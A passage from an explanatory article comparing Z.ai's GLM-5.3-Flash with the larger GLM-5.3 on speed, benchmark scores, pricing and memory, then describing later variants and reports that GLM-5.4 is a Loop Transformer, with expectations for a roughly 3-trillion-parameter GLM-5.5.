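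GLM-5.3 may also be faster than Flash. For ExploitGym, Z.ai assumed that GLM-5.3 generates 115 tokens per second, a figure from Artificial Analysis, which measures 52 for Flash. The measurements come from different dates, but they suggest that Flash isn't necessarily faster just because it does less arithmetic. Speed also depends on the provider's hardware and how many users share it.

GLM-5.3-Flash and the larger GLM-5.3 are level on AutomationBench and GDPval-AA, so their scores don't justify choosing the more expensive GLM-5.3 for office work and business software. Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, compared with $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3. Flash also accepts images, which GLM-5.3 does not, and its 8-bit weights need less than half the memory.

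Z.ai uses the same text settings for Flash and GLM-5.3, so a program can use both, sending screenshots and routine steps to Flash and hard bugs to GLM-5.3. The two models can't share a cache, however, so after each switch the model taking over has to process the conversation again.

### Later models

Z.ai has already built on Flash itself. The current documentation also lists GLM-5.3-FlashX, without explaining how it differs, and GLM-5.3-FlashX-Legal, which received further training on legal texts and tasks. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark for legal agents, this training raised the share of tasks in which the model meets all the criteria from 6.7% to 19.2%.

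Z.ai wrote in August that it was "scaling this recipe to larger models". The next large model, GLM-5.4, appeared on 23 November. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) notes that Z.ai hadn't yet published the model's parameter count, architecture details or benchmark results.

罗 (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, reports that GLM-5.4 is a Loop Transformer, which runs the same group of layers several times. This is the one known feature of its design, and it is new to the company's flagship models. If a model runs 20 layers three times, each token passes through 60 layers' worth of computation, but the model stores the weights of only 20. A mixture of experts instead adds stored parameters while keeping the computation per token low. A model can combine both. Nothing published so far shows whether GLM-5.4 also uses Flash's mix of linear and sparse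 attention. Z.ai plans to release the weights, and the configuration file would show whether GLM-5.4 does.

According to *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026), Zhipu's management expects to release GLM-5.5 in December with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the company's existing 745-billion-parameter base. At that size, GLM-5.3's attention design would need far more cache for a million-token text than Flash's would. GLM-5.5 is therefore likely to use Flash's design, though Z.ai has not confirmed this.
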